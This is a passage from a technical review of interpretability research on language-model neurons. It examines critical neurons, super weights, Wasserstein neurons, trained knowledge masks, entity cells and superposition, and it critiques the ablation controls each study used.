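Methods that score neurons one at a time could easily miss such a group. Dai and colleagues' score, for example, estimates the effect of switching off one neuron alone, and switching off any one of these four raised perplexity by at most about 3%. In three of the largest models, Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by gradient size and by activation size. Switching off as many as 1,000 neurons chosen by either ranking caused no comparable collapse.

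### Which units the search switches off

Qin and colleagues describe the three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B as three out of more than 1.1 billion, but never define that total. Most of the critical neurons belong to $W_{down}$. They are probably outputs of that matrix, so each is an entry that the block adds to the residual stream rather than a single MLP neuron. If the researchers had zeroed entries of $h$ instead, zeroing the matching outputs of $W_{gate}$ or $W_{up}$ would have caused the same collapse, because either one sets $h_i$ to zero. But they report that these two matrices contain no critical neurons.

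That claim is too strong, however. Switching off the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in these matrices raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 17.9 to 307 in the 1B model. Both increases exceed the tenfold threshold that defines a critical set, although these increases required switching off many more neurons.

The random controls also support this. In the 1B model, perplexity averaged 113 across 100 random choices of 1,000 outputs of $W_{up}$, with a standard deviation of 191. Perplexity could hardly fall much below 18, so a few choices must have done most of the harm. Some MLP neurons in the narrow sense are therefore probably important for all text, and a random control can include them by accident.

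### Super weights and very large activations

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, that removing a single parameter, which they call a super weight, can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Removing it raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. A super weight produces an equally rare and very large activation, and the researchers can find it by running the model once.

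Super weights are in $W_{down}$, so each one multiplies the activation of one MLP neuron and adds the result to one entry of the residual stream. Setting that neuron's activation to zero removes this product, just as removing the super weight does. A model with a super weight should therefore have at least one MLP neuron, in the narrow sense, whose removal damages all text.

Qin and colleagues argue that their result is stronger, because their models lost all ability, whereas removing a super weight only reduces accuracy. The difference may come from how the models were scored. If a program compares the probabilities a model gives to the options, even a model that would otherwise print backslashes picks one and is sometimes right. Qin and colleagues required the model to write out its answers to multiple-choice questions, so their models scored zero.

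Super weights are not easy to find in every model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that a weight's size is not enough to identify it as a super weight, and that zeroing the largest weights can have no effect. Super weights depend on which activations are unusually large, and this differs between model families. The paper confirms that super weights are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B.

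Sun and colleagues describe massive activations, which are very large activations that persist at fixed positions across layers. Liu and colleagues cited this work in discussing the collapse without the headquarters neurons. All three findings may concern one mechanism, in which a super weight writes a huge value to one entry of the stream and later layers rely on it. Masking that entry in the right layer would remove the value, just as deleting the weight does. Qin and colleagues did not check whether their critical neurons are the entries that super weights write to.

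### Linguistic ability or a stable network

Qin and colleagues conclude that critical neurons control core language processing. These neurons may instead carry little linguistic information but keep the residual stream in the range that later layers learned to handle.

One possible cause is the rescaling step before each block, which divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose a stream has 4,096 entries, one of them 1,000 and the rest of size 1. The root mean square is about 16, so the ordinary entries are scaled down to about 0.06 before they reach the next block. If an ablation removes the large entry, the root mean square falls to about 1, and the other entries arrive about 16 times as large as usual. The sign of the large entry doesn't matter, because the formula squares it.

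An experiment by Qin and colleagues fits this explanation. They multiplied the critical neurons' activations by various factors and measured perplexity:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,000 | 21,900 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than setting them to zero. If later layers mainly read information from these values, a reversed value should do at least as much harm as a missing one. Later layers therefore seem to depend more on the activations being large than on their having the correct sign.

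The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that had no information and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Without its critical neurons, Llama-3.3-70B reached 3.9 million, so it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. This is more typical of a network in an abnormal state than of one that merely lacks information. The argument doesn't apply to the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, because their perplexities stayed below the size of their vocabulary.

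A single repair experiment on one small model, OLMo-1B, offers limited support for the same view. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting the model's super weight and then training a patch for one row of a weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight. One row is too small to hold the model's grammar and vocabulary, so most of that knowledge must have survived elsewhere in the network.

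Qin and colleagues present three results as evidence against numerical instability. Perplexity after masking was nearly the same at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not a badly scaled residual stream. Removing the normalisation step from one layer at a time did not prevent the collapse, but the other layers were still normalised. They also report that the normalisation values did not change at all in any layer. This would be strong evidence against the rescaling explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with an output that changed completely. One would expect a difference of exactly zero if they had compared the normalisation step's learned weights, which masking does not change.

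The network could also depend on these values in ways other than rescaling. Qin and colleagues suggest a link with attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Mean ablation, which replaces each neuron's value with its average over varied text, would be the most direct test of whether the neurons carry information, but Qin and colleagues did not run it.

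### Neurons that separate similar inputs

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found a different group of neurons that matter for ordinary text. They selected neurons by pre-activation, which is a neuron's value in $W_{gate}\,x$ before the non-linear function. Over a large text, these values roughly follow a bell curve for most neurons but form several separate clusters for some.

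To measure this, the researchers rescale each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then compute the Wasserstein distance to a standard bell curve. This distance is the average amount the values would have to move to match the curve. The neurons with the highest distances, which the researchers call Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different values to inputs that are nearly alike. For example, one neuron in the model Pythia 1.4B separates the word "for" from "the". The researchers describe such neurons as entangled.

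In many of these neurons, the unusual structure is in the negative values. Older activation functions turned every negative value into zero, but those in most current models produce small negative outputs. Kong and colleagues therefore set only the negative pre-activations to zero. In a gated MLP block, this makes $h_i$ zero on tokens where the pre-activation is negative and leaves the neuron unchanged on all other tokens.

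Removing the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons per layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as did removing the top 5% in Qwen3 8B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

These neurons respond to a change of sign in the opposite way to Qin and colleagues' critical neurons. When Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative outputs of the top 2%, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, far more than when they removed those outputs. They point out that the reversal largely preserves the neurons' contribution to normalisation. The later layers must therefore depend on the sign itself, which suggests that these neurons carry information.

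### Controls that cause the same rise in perplexity

The rise in perplexity shows that Wasserstein neurons matter for text, but not whether they matter for grammar in particular. Kong and colleagues tested grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. The two sentences in each pair differ minimally, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Removing the negative values of the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons lowered Llama's score on TSE from 84.4% to 55.2%, while doing the same to equally many random neurons lowered it only to 84.1%.

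Disabling a random 1% of neurons hardly affects the model, so this control can't show whether the neurons for factual recall are specialised. Disabling Qin and colleagues' critical neurons would also make the model fail a grammar test, even though those neurons may have no grammatical function.

Kong and colleagues therefore added a control that damages ordinary text equally. They took the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances and raised their negative pre-activations to zero, adding neurons until perplexity matched the first experiment. If grammar had suffered only because the whole model was worse, it should have suffered about as much here. The table gives the change in points, with averages over eight benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and reading comprehension:

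| Model | Neurons changed | BLiMP | TSE | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lowest 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Top 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Lowest 50% | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Top 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Lowest 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Llama and Mistral show a double dissociation. Removing the Wasserstein neurons harmed grammar more, and removing the much larger control group harmed performance on the other benchmarks more, although both removals raised perplexity equally. In Qwen, removing the Wasserstein neurons also harmed grammar more, but the two removals harmed performance on the other benchmarks about equally.

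The control also has a weakness, because it compares 1% of neurons with 20% to 50%. Small changes to many neurons may affect a model differently from large changes to a few, whatever those neurons do. A small group of influential neurons whose values follow an ordinary bell curve would be a closer match.

"Grammar" is also a broad label for what the models lost. Scores on BLiMP, which covers more kinds of construction, fell much less than scores on TSE. In Llama, changing only the neurons in the first four layers raised the error rate by 20 points for words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative context. Changing the top 1% of neurons in Llama made determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs harder to predict than in the control, but not nouns or main verbs.

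This matters for factual recall, where the answer is usually a name. Llama's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 94.6% with all neurons intact, 95.4% with the Wasserstein neurons changed and 85.3% with the control group changed. A model can therefore get worse at predicting text in general and still answer questions that depend on knowledge. However, none of the benchmarks required the model to supply the object of a fact in the way Dai and colleagues' prompts did.

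Studies without such a control are harder to interpret. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used integrated gradients to find neurons in Llama 3 for predicting verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. They disabled these neurons, counted how often the predicted word changed its part of speech, and compared the result with disabling random neurons. A model that had started to print backslashes would also stop predicting verbs, so the test can't distinguish the loss of a grammatical function from general damage.

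### Comparing sentences with lists of non-words

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from neuroscience. To find the language areas of a person's brain, researchers compare brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave both kinds of text to 18 language models and selected a fixed number of units whose activity best distinguished the sentences from the made-up words.

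Ablating these units impaired the models' performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units. When the researchers applied the same approach to reasoning and social inference, they found specialised units in some models, but the results varied considerably between models.

Comparing sentences with lists of non-words selects units that respond to anything found only in the sentences, including grammar, familiar words, a topic and often facts about the world. A unit that responds to the names of countries could therefore be mistaken for a language unit. The selected units may also be more influential than others, as the random control in Kong and colleagues' study shows. A perplexity-matched control would help here too, because it could show whether performance drops more on language tasks than on other tasks when prediction of ordinary text is equally impaired.

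The language neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture* are yet another set, because that study looked only for neurons that help a model choose between two continuations.

### Three senses of "general-purpose"

Removing a neuron can damage all text for at least three reasons, and a rise in perplexity doesn't distinguish them. One is that the network needs the neuron's output to operate normally, which is probably true of many of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons. Removing such a neuron turns the model's text into nonsense and every fact disappears at once, but setting the neuron to its average activation, or making a small repair, should restore most of what was lost. The neuron is general-purpose under zero ablation even if it conveys nothing about the text.

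Other neurons supply grammatical information. Their function is quite narrow, but removing them raises perplexity on any text because nearly every sentence contains determiners and auxiliary verbs. The Wasserstein neurons in Llama and Mistral are the best example. Without such neurons, a model might produce "Paris" in a badly formed sentence, so a test that checks only for the name could miss the damage.

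A third kind of neuron would help to predict many sorts of word, including function words and names. Removing it should make text gradually less fluent and lower the probability of "Paris" along with many other words, and setting it to its average activation should not repair the loss. This kind matters most for factual recall, because a neuron that gives moderate support to every answer is easy to mistake for one that supports a particular fact. It also has the least direct evidence. Qin and colleagues' search stops at the first few neurons that cause a collapse, Kong and colleagues selected neurons by the shape of their values, and AlKhamissi and colleagues' comparison can't separate general fluency from grammar or knowledge.

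## Isolating the parameters of one fact in one task

Researchers who select neurons by rank must then look for those that support every answer, as Chen and colleagues did when they deleted the neurons that recurred across questions. Training a binary mask avoids this step because the selection itself compares the target with a set of controls. The mask assigns each neuron a 1 (on) or a 0 (off), and an optimiser adjusts these values until switching off the chosen neurons harms the target but not the controls.

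### How a mask differs from a ranking

Gradient methods can't adjust a switch that is either on or off, so each neuron gets a continuous number instead. A sigmoid function converts this number to a value between 0 and 1, and values above 0.5 count as 1. The optimiser ignores this rounding when it computes gradients. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Unlike a ranking, which scores neurons one at a time, a mask is evaluated with all its neurons switched off together. A mask can therefore include groups of neurons that matter only in combination, such as Qin and colleagues' four critical neurons.

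Joint selection also means that a set of neurons can be specific to one fact even if some neurons in it aren't. In an invented example, zeroing neuron A lowers the probability of "Paris" for France by 0.4 and of "Rome" for Italy by 0.2. Zeroing neuron B raises the probability of "Rome" by 0.2 and leaves "Paris" unchanged. If the effects add up, zeroing both neurons lowers only the probability of "Paris", although A supports both answers. Optimisation that penalises lowering "Rome" can therefore favour adding B to the mask.

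### Protecting other facts and ordinary text

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) trained masks on four sizes of GPT-2. Each mask targeted 11 to 40 related facts, such as "A chart is a map". They trained some masks over individual weights and others over neurons, where switching off a neuron removes all the weights that read from it in one matrix. Only the upper half of the layers could be masked.

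Their training minimises a loss with four terms. The suppression term pushes the model's predictions for the target facts towards equal probability for every token. One maintenance term keeps its predictions for thousands of other facts close to the original ones, and another does the same for ordinary text from Wikipedia. A sparsity term penalises large masks.

The table shows the change in perplexity in GPT-2 Small, averaged over seven target groups. Before any removal, perplexity was 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on ordinary text.

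| Removed | Share of the maskable parameters | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mask over weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Trained mask over neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks worked as intended, but the neuron masks harmed recall of other facts more than masking random neurons did, even though training penalised that harm. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the neurons for the target facts also represent other knowledge and can't be fully separated from it, whereas single weights are fine-grained enough to separate. The neuron masks harmed performance on ordinary text less than masking random neurons did, so the target facts shared neurons mostly with other facts rather than with text in general.

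Dropping one maintenance term at a time shows that both are needed. Without the term for ordinary text, weight masks raised perplexity on ordinary text by 25.9 and on other facts by only 9.0. Without the term for other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by 1,697.5, while perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.2. A mask can therefore severely damage recall in general while barely changing perplexity on Wikipedia.

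The masks also depended on the random seed used in training. Three weight masks trained for the same facts had only 3% to 4% of their combined weights in common. Masks trained for different facts with the same seed overlapped about as much (3.6%), so the overlap is not evidence that training found the weights for particular facts. Neuron masks for the same facts overlapped more, at 34% to 44%. Removing all the weights chosen under any of three seeds raised perplexity on the target facts about five times as much as removing one mask, but it also harmed performance on the controls. The model therefore keeps some ability to express the facts after one mask is removed, and removing the other masks can reduce it further.

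### The losses for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues adapted this method to a narrower target, a single fact in a single question format (they call the format a "task"). They wanted to know whether a model uses the same parameters to name the capital of France in answer to an open question as it does to pick "Paris" from a list. Their masks cover the attention heads and MLP neurons (entries of $h$) in all layers.

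Let $f^*$ be the target fact and $t^*$ the target format. Let $p(f,t)$ be the probability that the intact model gives to the first token of the right answer, and $p_m(f,t)$ the same probability with the selected components set to zero. The necessity loss is

$$L_{nec} = \left(p_m(f^*,t^*) - \tau\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the chance level: 0 when the model has to produce the answer, 0.25 with four options and 0.5 with two. This loss is low when the model can no longer do better than chance on the target. For formats with options, an extra term moves the lost probability to the wrong options, so that the model still gives an answer.

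The sufficiency loss concerns a prompt from which the subject is missing. The researchers replace "France" with placeholder letters, so that the prompt reads "What is the capital city of xx?", and then give the selected components the activations they had on the original prompt. If $q_m(f,t)$ is the resulting probability of the right answer,

$$L_{suff} = \left(q_m(f^*,t^*) - p(f^*,t^*)\right)^2$$

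This is low when the transplanted activations bring "Paris" back to its normal probability.

The specificity loss covers other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats:

$$L_{spec} = \underset{f' \neq f^*}{\mathrm{mean}}\left(p_m(f',t^*) - p(f',t^*)\right)^2 + \sum_{t' \neq t^*}\left(p_m(f^*,t') - p(f^*,t')\right)^2 + \dots$$

The dots stand for two matching terms for the transplant, which should not restore answers to anything but the target. The whole loss is

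$$L = L_{nec} + L_{suff} + L_{spec} + 10\,L_{spar}$$

where $L_{spar}$ is the share of heads selected plus the share of neurons selected. Selecting 1% of the neurons adds 0.1 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the other terms by more than that.

Unlike Bayazit and colleagues, Elhelo and colleagues include no term in their loss that penalises damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. Their controls are other facts of the same relation in the same format, and the same fact in other formats.

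### Effects on the target and the controls

The five relations were a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, a company's headquarters and a musician's instrument. The questions were open, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice or true-or-false, or asked which of two options is wrong. Three relations also had two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country that contains this landmark?"

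The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B, with 437 target facts across the three models. The researchers included a fact only if the model reliably answered questions about it in every format. They trained each mask on five wordings of the prompt and tested it on two others. They trained the masks for each fact one after another, and no component could be in more than one of them.

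The representative case is the official languages of 22 countries in OLMo-2-7B. Zeroing the components selected for a fact in one format lowered accuracy on that target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Transplanting the activations into prompts without the country's name restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by removing the name. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the target fell by 10% to 93% and changed elsewhere by at most 2%.

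The neuron masks for one fact in two formats stayed mostly separate even when the researchers dropped the rule against sharing components. Their average intersection over union was 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random neurons from the same layers. If the masks were equally large, about a tenth of each mask's neurons were also in the other. In that case, the random figure also implies that each mask contained at most about 0.8% of the MLP neurons. In a model with 350,000 MLP neurons, that is up to about 2,800, which is a lot for one fact in one format.

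Elhelo and colleagues combine the results into an entanglement score, the average of three quantities: the share of the target's accuracy that survived, the change on other facts, and the change in other formats. A score of 0 means that the ablation destroyed the target and changed nothing else. The average was 0.21 for formats in which the model judges or chooses between given answers and 0.11 for formats in which it produces the answer. They conclude that the parameters for judging and choosing are more entangled with those for other formats than the parameters for producing answers are.

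However, the score doesn't necessarily measure sharing. An ablation that removed only 40% of the target's accuracy and harmed nothing else would score $(0.6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.20$, almost the same as the average for judging and choosing. Incomplete suppression could result from sharing, because the specificity loss stops the optimiser from removing neurons that other answers depend on. But it could also mean that the model has more ways to recognise a correct answer than to produce one.

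### Evidence from training and from answers

Two further tests don't use masks. If a model stored each fact once for all formats, a fact it could already give in one format should become available in another as soon as the model could handle that other format. Elhelo and colleagues checked this in 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. In 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations tested, the fact was not available by the predicted point. For the 32B model, the figure was 50.3%.

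The prediction is strict because the researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it reliably answered 25% of the facts in it. A model just past this threshold may still fail on most of the facts it can give in other formats because it handles this one poorly, so some of the failures are weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

The other test was whether the sum of a fact's general difficulty and a format's general difficulty accounts for the log probability of the right answer. It did not in the final 7B model, where particular combinations of fact and format explained a further 23% of the variance. But log probability cannot exceed 0, so combinations can appear to matter even when the influences on the answer simply add up, and the same problem affects the masks.

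### What a successful mask proves

A successful mask proves that these models contain a specific set of heads and neurons tied to one answer in one format. With that set switched off, the model mostly fails to give the answer in that format but still succeeds on the tested controls. Because the mask also works on held-out wordings, the optimiser is unlikely to have merely overfitted to the training prompts.

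This doesn't show that the model has a separate store for each format. Elhelo and colleagues argue that if the model had one shared store and separate machinery for reading it out in each format, removing the store would harm the fact in every format, and removing a format's machinery would harm every fact in that format. They saw neither effect, so they regard both possibilities as ruled out.

But a mask could also weaken both parts a little. Suppose "Paris" normally has a score 6 units above its only rival, which gives it a probability of 0.998, and that every other answer has the same lead. One group of neurons supports "Paris" in all formats, and removing it costs 4 units. Another supports all answers to open questions, and removing it also costs 4. With both groups off, the results would be:

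| Question | Lead left | Probability of the right answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, open question | −2 | 0.12 | wrong |
| France, multiple choice | 2 | 0.88 | right |
| Italy, open question | 2 | 0.88 | right |

Only the target fails, although neither group is specific to it. The specificity loss would do little to prevent this, because each control adds only 0.014 to the loss, while the target's error falls from almost 1 to 0.01. Elhelo and colleagues scored their ablations by accuracy, which would not change on the controls. Measuring the right answer's margin on each control before and after the ablation would show whether this happened.

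Measuring accuracy, which is less sensitive than perplexity, may also help explain why Elhelo and colleagues could isolate neurons when Bayazit and colleagues could not. Elhelo and colleagues also targeted one fact instead of a group, had far fewer facts to protect, and used larger models in which every layer could be masked.

A successful mask also doesn't show that ordinary recall uses only the selected parameters. In the transplant test, as with Hanna and colleagues' circuits, the altered prompt still provides everything it shares with the original, so the selected components only have to supply what the missing name would have supplied. Elhelo and colleagues caution that other parameters may contribute, and they leave open how many different sets could support recall of one fact. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), which trained masks over attention heads, likewise treats the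 selected heads as one valid solution among possible others.

This limits what masks can reveal about neurons shared with general text generation. Suppose recall of "Paris" depends on 1,000 neurons, of which 900 also support other facts. Training a mask to spare other facts will tend to leave those 900 switched on and switch off enough other neurons to prevent the recall. The result would look highly specific even though nine tenths of the neurons needed for the answer were shared. Liu and colleagues' rankings had the opposite tendency, and larger sets did more damage to other relations.

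Elhelo and colleagues did not report perplexity on ordinary text, so the selected neurons might still affect it. They also did not report ablating an equal number of random components. The controls in the same format make a complete collapse very unlikely, because the model could not still answer questions about Italy if it were printing backslashes. But these controls would not reveal a slight loss of fluency, which could matter in another of the researchers' experiments, where the model writes several sentences before it answers.

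### When the model reasons before answering

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that this can help even with simple facts, allowing models to give correct answers they almost never reached without it. Elhelo and colleagues suspected that reasoning gives a model access to the parameters it uses for other question formats. When it reasons about a multiple-choice question, for instance, it may write "This landmark is in Egypt", which is more like filling in a blank than choosing an option.

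They reused their masks to test this. With the selected components at zero, the model wrote up to 200 tokens of reasoning and then gave its answer. The main example is the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, and they report a similar pattern for the other relations and models:

| Components set to zero | Loss of accuracy, direct answer | Loss of accuracy, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
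| Those for the fact in the format tested | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
| Those for the fact in another format (the most harmful one) | at most 8% | 11% to 31% |

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the parameters of several formats. It can work around the loss of one format's parameters, but it also gets worse when those of another format are missing, even though a direct answer does not need them.

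The larger losses in the second row might instead come from slight damage to text generation. The masks were trained to preserve the first token of a direct answer, not 200 tokens of free text. If the ablation gave each token a 0.1% chance of an error that spoils the final answer, the effect on a direct answer would be too small to notice. Over 200 tokens, however, the chance of at least one such error would be $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or 18%, in the middle of the observed range. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so the real rate would have to be somewhat higher. It could still be hard to detect in perplexity, because one badly predicted token in 1,000 barely raises it.

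Other work makes this explanation plausible, though none of it used these masks. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that mathematical errors planted in a model's intermediate steps lowered final accuracy by 18% on average, but by only 3% to 7% in some large models. Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which deletes weights so that a model needs less computation and does not target any fact. As a fraction of the accuracy each format had to lose, the drop was 0.21 when models had to write the answer and 0.05 when they only had to rate given options. Untargeted damage that is obvious in one format can therefore be nearly invisible in another. But their method removed half the weights in the layers it pruned, a far larger intervention than a mask.

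Choosing the most harmful format also inflates the figures. For each fact, Elhelo and colleagues took the worst result among four other formats, separately for direct answers and for reasoning. If each ablation independently made 5% of the facts fail, the worst of four would show a loss of $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. On the same assumption, the reported losses correspond to about 2% per ablation for direct answers and 3% to 9% for reasoning. Reasoning still loses more than direct answers, but the difference is smaller than the reported figures suggest.

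General damage can't explain the first row of the table, where reasoning reduced the loss, because slips over a long output alone would have made the model do worse with reasoning. The model must have reached the answer another way, possibly through other formats' parameters. Gekhman and colleagues identified two other possible mechanisms. First, extra tokens give a model more computation, even if they mean nothing. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 55.4% of one set of questions correctly when its reasoning was replaced with repetitions of "Let me think.", compared with 45.7% without reasoning. Second, recalling related facts along the way makes the answer easier to reach. Neither mechanism requires separate parameters for each format. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly concludes that reasoning mainly helps models reach facts they have already encoded.

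The two explanations of the second row make different predictions about unrelated facts. If reasoning about a landmark in Egypt uses that fact's parameters for other formats, removing the corresponding parameters for a landmark in Peru should not lower accuracy on the Egyptian one. Slight damage to text generation would lower accuracy whichever landmark's parameters were removed. Elhelo and colleagues plot a similar comparison, the accuracy after reasoning on other facts in the ablated format, but do not discuss it as a test of this alternative. Both explanations could be partly right, since an ablation may remove a route to the fact and also make the text slightly worse.

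### Neurons for a single entity

A mask trained to spare the other formats would have to leave out any neuron that the model needs whenever it deals with France. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons of this kind, which they call entity cells. They did not train a mask but ranked MLP neurons by how strongly and consistently each responded to one name. For Donald Trump, the prompts included "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". If $z$ is a neuron's activation at the last token of the name, rescaled by its mean and standard deviation on 399 general prompts, the score is

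$$S = \frac{(\mathrm{mean}\ z)^2}{\mathrm{sd}\ z}$$

A neuron with an average $z$ of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across the prompts scores 100. With a standard deviation of 5, it scores 20. For 99% of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, the highest-scoring neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

A ranking by activity doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a ranking by correlation and a causal test picked out the same neuron in only one of five models. Yona and colleagues therefore also intervened on the neurons. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered the model's score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for facts about Trump barely changed (0.996). Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test that also checked that the model had not collapsed.

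Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary. However, multiplying an activation by −3 changes the neuron's output four times as much as zeroing it would, and adds a signal in the opposite direction that could push later layers toward a wrong answer. The model might still recall the fact if the neuron were only zeroed.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", put an average of many entities' activations in its place, and then set one entity's neuron to a high value. For 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its five most likely first tokens. With another entity's neuron, or with the average alone, the figure was 1.8%. This is strong evidence that one neuron can direct the model to facts about one entity. The success rate is probably somewhat too high, because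 the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and kept the best.

Some neurons ranked first for more than one name: one for Troy and Helen of Troy, another for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and a third for Japan and the Empire of Japan. These names are so closely related that the neurons may still be quite specialised. The results were much weaker in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 40 neurons passed the first test, and five of those passed the second. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 passed the second, but reversing the target's neuron also affected the control entity.

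If OLMo-2 or Gemma-2 has neurons like the one for Obama, Elhelo and colleagues' masks would tend to miss them, because switching them off would harm recall of a fact in every format. A model could then need one neuron to recall anything about France and thousands of others to name France's capital in answer to an open question, and the masks would show only the second group.

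## Neurons with several roles and features as another unit

Yona and colleagues found neurons for Barack Obama and Donald Trump that each seem to have one role, but other neurons may have several. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. If one neuron helps to recall a French city, predict a chess move and complete a recipe, there may be no answer to whether it is general-purpose or specialised.

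Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, give a reason to expect neurons with several roles. Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 MLP neurons and was trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens, so it probably knows more facts than it has neurons, in which case some neurons must serve several facts. Those facts may be related, however. A neuron that responds to the relation "capital of" would serve about 200 facts but still have one role.

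### Three features in two neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about France. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a layer with $N$ dimensions in a toy network could represent many more than $N$ features, provided that the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

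Suppose two neurons represent three features. Text about France gives them the activations (1, 0), text about chess gives (−0.5, 0.87), and text about cookery gives (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart. Later layers can measure a feature by multiplying the current activations by that feature's pair, entry by entry, adding the two products, and treating a negative total as 0. The results are:

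| Text about | Both neurons on | Neuron 1 at zero | Neuron 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | France 1 | nothing | France 1 |
| Chess | chess 1 | chess 0.75 | chess 0.25, cookery 0.25 |
| Cookery | cookery 1 | cookery 0.75 | chess 0.25, cookery 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes the France feature and weakens the chess and cookery features. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves France intact but makes chess and cookery indistinguishable to later layers. If 0.75 is enough for the model to answer questions about chess and cookery correctly, neuron 1 would look specialised for France in an accuracy test.

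The scheme depends on sparsity. On a text about both France and chess, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature has a measured value of 0.5 instead of 1. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 2% of the texts about France have this problem.

To remove France without affecting chess, a researcher could measure how much of the France feature is present and subtract that amount of its direction. On a text about chess the measured amount is 0, so nothing changes. The method works only because negative totals count as 0. Removing everything along the France direction on every text would be the same as setting neuron 1 to 0.

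Chen and colleagues also review the research that followed the work on toy networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) decomposed the neurons of a language model into features that were easier to interpret, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) found abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Some of those features both responded to an abstract behaviour and caused it.

A neuron may also help with one question and hinder another. Li, Pang and colleagues looked for neurons that consistently help or hinder a whole task (*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, 2026). They used five multiple-choice questions per task, each with its options in three orders, and ranked the neurons for each question by integrated gradients. They discarded any neuron that was among the most helpful for one question and the most harmful for another. The remaining neurons look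 consistent partly because of this filter. Even a neuron that helps with 80% of questions and hinders the other 20% would have a 33% chance of helping with all five.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

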